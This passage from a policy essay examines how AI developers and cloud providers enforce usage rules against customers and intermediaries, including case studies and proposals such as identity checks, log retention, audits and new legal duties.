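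Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. The federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the designation. Nolan reported that by late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

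The contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the department had spent the full amount, $100 million a year would have been about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. The designation threatened much more revenue, because it could drive away customers that also sell to the military. Anthropic's executives told the court in March that the designation might cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. According to Nolan, the S-1 warns that the fight could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whoever wins in court.

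Anthropic's case is the best example so far of a developer enforcing its rules against a powerful customer. It kept two restrictions that protect other people, even after the customer had threatened it with heavy losses. Keeping them did not weaken a competitor and brought no obvious commercial gain beyond Anthropic's reputation.

Anthropic's firmness with the Pentagon is not a good guide to how it would handle an ordinary enforcement case. The two restrictions had become a public test of what Anthropic stands for, and its employees and customers were watching. Giving way would have damaged the company in ways that overlooking a suspicious account at a coding tool would not. Amodei and his colleagues also made the decision themselves, whereas a safety analyst and an account manager may settle the coding-tool case. The Pentagon also told Anthropic exactly what it wanted to be able to do, which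 a customer hiding a breach would not do.

### A talking bear and a military intelligence unit

FoloToy, a small toy company in Singapore, sold a teddy bear called Kumma that answered children's questions using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that had tested AI toys, reported that Kumma told testers where to find knives in a house and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Within days OpenAI told the group that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies.

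FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety review. About a week later it resumed sales, and the press soon reported that customers could again choose OpenAI models for the bear. OpenAI's rules had forbidden such content throughout, and the bear's conversations had passed through OpenAI's API, but the suspension happened only because of an outsider with a shop-bought toy.

The maker of a $99 teddy bear can't have supplied a noticeable part of OpenAI's revenue, while a story about a toy that talks to children about sex could have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. In the decision rule, R was tiny and p was close to one, because the damaging publicity had already begun. Every theory of enforcement predicts a quick suspension here, so the case doesn't help us choose between them. But it shows that a developer will switch off a whole product over what the product says, without first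 asking for changes, when the maker is small and the evidence is public.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

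That took 50 days from publication. Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology once. In May it said it had found no evidence of a breach, but admitted that it could not see everything customers did. In the second investigation it again did not read the customer's data, but it found support for parts of the newspaper's story in its own business records, such as invoices, emails and internal documents. A supplier that has promised not to read its customers' files can therefore still check some accusations if they are specific enough.

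The sanction was narrow. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article. Microsoft's response fits the prediction that a supplier will prefer a measure an important customer can tolerate. But cutting off the whole ministry would have punished many people who had nothing to do with the surveillance, so a supplier that didn't care about the money might have chosen the same sanction.

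Microsoft was acting as a cloud provider, and most of what it withdrew was storage, not access to a frontier model. With annual revenue of about $280 billion, it could afford to lose all of the ministry's business. Its employees had also protested for months, including inside Smith's office, which gave it a reason to act that was unrelated to the contract.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

Developers find some serious breaches themselves. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into other organisations' systems. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, spent about ten days tracing it, and banned accounts as it identified them. Because the attackers were using Anthropic's own tool, the company could see both the text and the accounts.

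Developers still get a good deal of their evidence from outsiders, even when they can see clearly how customers use their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for fake romances, investment fraud and police impersonation. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, where people can come across the scammers' messages.

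The table sets the named cases beside the espionage campaign.

| Case | Who found the problem | Customer's size | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and FoloToy, November 2025 | A consumer group | Very small | Suspended within days, reportedly restored within weeks |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Journalists | Large ministry, but a tiny part of Microsoft's revenue | Some services disabled 50 days after the report |
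| Anthropic and the spies, September 2025 | Anthropic | A group of accounts with no known commercial weight | Accounts banned over about ten days |
| Anthropic and Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Nobody had to; Anthropic changed the rule | Several hundred million dollars of revenue in total | Sales barred under the new rule |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | No established breach | Up to $200 million over two years, with far more at risk indirectly | Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions |

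The smallest customer, FoloToy, received the fastest and harshest treatment, while the ministry's was slower and milder. This is consistent with developers being more patient with larger customers, but the cases are too few and too different to separate the effect of size from the difficulty of the investigation. Anyone could check the evidence against FoloToy by talking to one of its toy bears, whereas Microsoft had to reconstruct a secret agency's use of its cloud from invoices and emails.

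None of these cases involves an intermediary that supplied a large part of a frontier developer's revenue and whose users broke the rules. If Anthropic had cut off a major coding tool for that reason, the public would almost certainly know, because engineers who used it would have lost Claude overnight and complained, as they did over Windsurf. Anthropic may have taken milder steps without the public hearing of them, such as asking a large tool maker to remove fifty users or throttling its access for a weekend.

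## Proposals to make enforcement depend less on the developer's revenue

A developer currently decides for itself whether to act against a large customer, usually on evidence that few outsiders see. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described a then-new arrangement in which the developer keeps its model on its own servers, lets people use it remotely and blocks those who break the rules. Shevlane acknowledged the objection that developers might decide poorly about access because they profit from selling it. Governments or independent bodies could set the standards, or a central body could host many developers' models and decide who may use them.

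Frontier developers adopted the arrangement but kept control of the decisions. Most later proposals also leave the decision with the developer, but would change what it knows or what it loses by enforcing its rules.

### Identity checks by the intermediary

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power should have to check who their customers are, as banks do, so that the US government could learn who was training powerful models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published draft rules for foreign customers that also covered resellers of cloud services, according to Lawfare. Those rules dealt with training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that checking the people who use a finished model is harder, because they send a very large number of small requests, often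 generated by software.

The maker of a coding tool could verify each user, perhaps through an employer's email system or a payment card, and give that person a permanent code. The tool would send the AI developer this code with every request, along with a note of how the user was verified. The developer would never learn the user's name but could count the alarms set off by requests with each code. If the alarms for a code mounted up, the developer would send the code back to the tool maker, who would look up the user.

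The tool maker would pay for this. If the system cost $100,000 to build (an invented figure), that would be 0.02% of what the hypothetical $500 million customer pays the developer each year, but twice what the $50,000 customer pays. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies building on a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. The developer could give these companies the software or exempt the smallest of them, though an exemption would give criminals a reason to prefer the exempt tools.

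The developer would also have to trust the tool maker's answers. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found that fifteen could rely on existing commercial technology, but only if the company serving the model cooperates. Some sellers lie about what they sell. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 connections offered by unofficial resellers, and seven gave answers that didn't match the model the seller had named. Most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. Established tool makers have more to lose by lying than these resellers do, and a developer could test them by opening accounts under false names.

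Developers have a commercial reason to want identity checks. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Reliable checks by intermediaries might have let it keep serving some Americans. But identity checks wouldn't stop a developer from ignoring alarms about a customer it wants to keep, even if fifty were recorded against that customer's code.

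### Stored logs as a condition of access

Anthropic has tried requiring customers to accept storage of their requests if they want to use its best models. In August 2026 it wrote that the policy would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI announced the day the article was published that it would keep offering zero data retention, and Anthropic backed down two weeks later. A law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of acting first.

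The two companies then designed monitoring systems that differ in who receives the alerts. Anthropic's sends its findings to the customer. In the system described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI also learns the type and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide on a sanction. OpenAI's staff can't read the text unless the customer shares it for an appeal.

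OpenAI's design is better for a coding tool when the users suspected of breaking the rules are also paying the developer, because it at least alerts the developer to possible violations. The developer could still do nothing, but it couldn't later claim ignorance, which might increase any damages a court ordered it to pay.

The customer bears most of the cost. Anthropic charges nothing for its system, but a customer that keeps the logs in its own cloud account pays the cloud company to store and move the data. Amazon customers will soon have to decide whether to use the system, because Amazon's temporary offer of zero data retention on Fable 5.1 runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's announcement.

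Mandatory logging can also undermine approvals that companies have already given. InfoQ (2026) argued that Bedrock had passed customers' legal and security reviews because model developers never saw the customers' data. Someone could also steal the stored logs, even if the customer holds them.

### Sanctions aimed at one end user

Suspending fifty people costs a developer far less than suspending the tool they use. If the $500 million customer has a million users who all use the model equally, the fifty account for $25,000 a year. With the same profit margin and rate of returning business as before, the developer would lose $7,500 in profit by removing them. It would remove them if it saw a 1 in 130,000 chance that keeping them would lead to a $1 billion loss, but it would suspend the whole tool only if it saw at least a 15% chance of that loss.

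The developer may ban people too readily because banning them costs it almost nothing. In the earlier example, 60 people asked for both an encryption program and a way to delete backups, and ten of them were honest. If the developer banned all 60, the honest ten would need a quick appeal to someone who can read their requests, probably the tool maker.

A contract could give the tool maker 24 hours to suspend a user after receiving the user's code and a description of the breach. The tool maker would confirm the suspension and look for the user's other accounts. If it missed the deadline, the developer would block the code itself. OpenAI's terms already allow something similar for accounts it can identify.

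*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an AI agent to its owner, using the fact that a company hosting a model logs each request against an account. If the agent runs inside a coding tool, the trace may lead only to the tool maker's account. The paper also mentions an attacker who used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. If only one developer bans such an attacker, they can still use the other developer's model.

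Developers could share lists of people and companies they have barred, but this carries an antitrust risk. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early plan for dealing with dangerous models after release, accepts information sharing only if it doesn't violate antitrust law. If competing developers that sell their own coding tools exchanged names and then all refused to supply the same independent tool maker, that company could accuse them of agreeing to a boycott.

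The legal risk is lower if developers share stolen passwords, payment details and descriptions of attacks, and each decides alone what to do. US law already protects banks that tell each other about suspected money laundering, and developers could ask for similar protection. Even a lawful shared list could do serious harm, because someone added by mistake might lose access to every leading model at once.

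### Outside audits of large accounts

Facebook's treatment of app makers shows what such an audit would look for, and how it could fail. Facebook let outside companies build apps that drew on its users' data through its API. They only had to tick a box accepting its terms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). The department alleged that Facebook's enforcement of those terms "was influenced by the financial benefit" that rule-breaking app makers brought it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the case, so no court tested the allegation, but the case is still the closest precedent for what critics suspect AI developers of doing.

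A 2012 government order placed Facebook under outside assessment. The complaint alleges that Facebook never told the assessor it was treating app makers unequally. The 2019 settlement therefore required assessors to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, as Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty* reported.

An auditor could take all of an AI developer's serious alarms from the past year, sample some from the largest accounts and some from small ones, and compare how the developer responded. If the developer had restricted the account or removed the user in 40% of small-account cases but only 20% of large-account cases, an auditor who sampled about 80 cases from each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. The auditor would need more cases if many of the alarms came from the same few tool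 makers.

A gap wouldn't by itself prove favouritism, so the auditor would also have to read the reasons staff gave at the time and check whether they had tried to remove the individual offenders.

If the developer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment reduced. Instead, all frontier developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors at random. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a broader scheme of model assessments and suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A government auditor would need enough staff, and customers might object more strongly to officials reading their code than to a private firm doing so under a confidentiality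 agreement. If customers held the logs, the auditor would need their permission or a legal right to see the logs.

### Enforcement reports by size and route

Publishing enforcement figures would cost less than audits. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of information: where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what harm results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same categories. Neither paper proposes publishing enforcement figures by customer size, but these would link harm to the kind of customer involved.

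Anthropic could report how many of its roughly 250 customers that spend more than $10 million a year set off a serious alarm, how many were warned, throttled or suspended, and how long each step took. The same figures for smaller customers, split between its own API and the cloud marketplaces, would show whether enforcement varied with a customer's size or how it bought access. Anthropic's single total of banned accounts can't show this.

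Amazon would have to supply part of the data for Fable on Bedrock, because its staff review the text there. A group of 250 customers is large enough to hide most of them, but if only one had lost access, competitors could probably guess which. Publishing the data a year late would make guessing harder.

A developer that dislikes the figures could change them by calling a suspension a "pause" or by setting its alarms to go off less often. Fixed definitions would limit this. A listed company such as Anthropic also has a legal reason not to publish figures it knows are misleading, because its shareholders could sue.

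### Enforcement staff who don't answer to sales

Under the Facebook settlement, only a committee of the board, not the chief executive, can remove the company's compliance officers. The chief executive and the compliance officers must also regularly certify that the company is following the order, and either can face criminal penalties for certifying falsely.

According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, Facebook must also enforce its terms against app makers "based solely on the severity, nature, and impact of the violation", the app maker's malicious conduct or past violations, and the law. These criteria don't include how much the app maker pays Facebook. An AI developer could adopt the same rule without waiting for a regulator.

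A developer could hide customers' payments from the staff who judge alarms. Account managers could still explain, for example, that a suspicious program was a backup tool, but they would have to do so in writing and leave out what the customer pays. If an executive overruled the safety staff, a board committee would see the file. These changes would add salary costs and slow decisions. Hiding payments would work less well for the largest customers, since everyone at Anthropic knows that Cursor is a big account. Staff who own shares would also still gain when revenue grows.

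Such a rule can be narrow. The order covers Meta's terms for app makers but not its rules for advertisers. In 2025, according to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta still limited how much revenue its staff could give up when acting against suspicious advertisers. A developer that adopts the rule voluntarily can also drop it when a costly case comes up.

### Duties that already exist

The law could require a reluctant developer to act against a customer. Most existing law on frontier models addresses the dangers of the models themselves and contains little about which customers a developer must restrict.

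EU law mainly requires companies to pass information down the supply chain, but enforcing a usage policy requires information about end users to pass up it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the documents in the case of a bank that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model. The developer describes the model to the bank, the bank gives instructions to its personnel department, and the department explains its decisions to job applicants.

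The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to monitor models after release. But a company that sells a coding tool has no general duty to tell the model's developer who the tool's users are. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the main rule that shifts responsibility. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", such as a tool for screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must cooperate with it. This rule doesn't apply to an ordinary coding tool, because such a tool isn't high-risk.

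California's law, SB 53, applies in full to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic publishes a framework for complying with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition would usually not cover cases where criminals direct a coding tool to write ransomware.

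Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of the leading proposals, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. A sponsor said it focused only on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), so intermediaries would not have duties under it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised version and two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

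| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers | What it asks of a coding tool built on their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers' duties began in August 2025 and fines in August 2026 | Document models; for the most capable, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Little, unless it changes the model substantially or builds a high-risk system |
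| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Audits and incident reports | Nothing, on its sponsor's account |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | No duty described |
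| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators; pay for a model's unintended actions against third parties | No duty described |

The draft SAFE AI Act would increase the developer's loss from a breach (L in the decision rule), but mainly when an AI agent does damage nobody asked for. The increase might not apply to ransomware that a criminal requested.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year. For Anthropic, the limit based on 2025 revenue was about $138 million, slightly less than the $150 million it would cost to cut off the hypothetical large customer. In 2027 the limit will pass $1 billion. However, the EU can impose the fine only when a developer breaches a duty in the AI Act, and failing to enforce usage rules against one customer isn't necessarily a breach.

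### New duties for developers and cloud companies

Cloud companies could enforce rules that a developer would rather ignore. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power keep records of their customers, verify what they do and cut off those who break the law. It focuses mainly on customers who train or run very large models of their own. Ready-made models such as Claude on Bedrock fall outside its scope, although it suggests the same functions could help there.

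Amazon knows which companies buy Claude on Bedrock and how much they use, so it could check a tool maker's claims without Anthropic's help, though it would have to pay for extra staff. But it also earns fees from those companies, owns part of Anthropic and sells its own coding tools. A legal duty to police its customers would give it another reason to inspect competing tools and another way to shut them out. Heim and colleagues expected little harm to competition because their scheme covered only customers with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That reasoning wouldn't apply if cloud companies had to check every business that buys Claude.

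A law could divide the duty of enforcement between tool makers and developers. The tool maker would have to identify its users and remove offenders, and the developer would have to act on serious alarms and suspend any tool maker that refuses to carry out its duties. Small tool makers would need lighter duties or help with the cost. Putting the whole duty on developers would be simpler, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects that it would make them liable for things they can't know or control. The same objection applies to putting it all on the tool maker, which can't fix a flaw in the model.

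A fine for ignoring serious alarms would have to be very large if the developer could respond to them only by cutting off the whole tool. If regulators caught one ignored alarm in four, a developer that cared only about money would give up the $500 million customer only if the fine exceeded $600 million. If the developer could remove just the fifty users, a fine of just over $30,000 would be enough.
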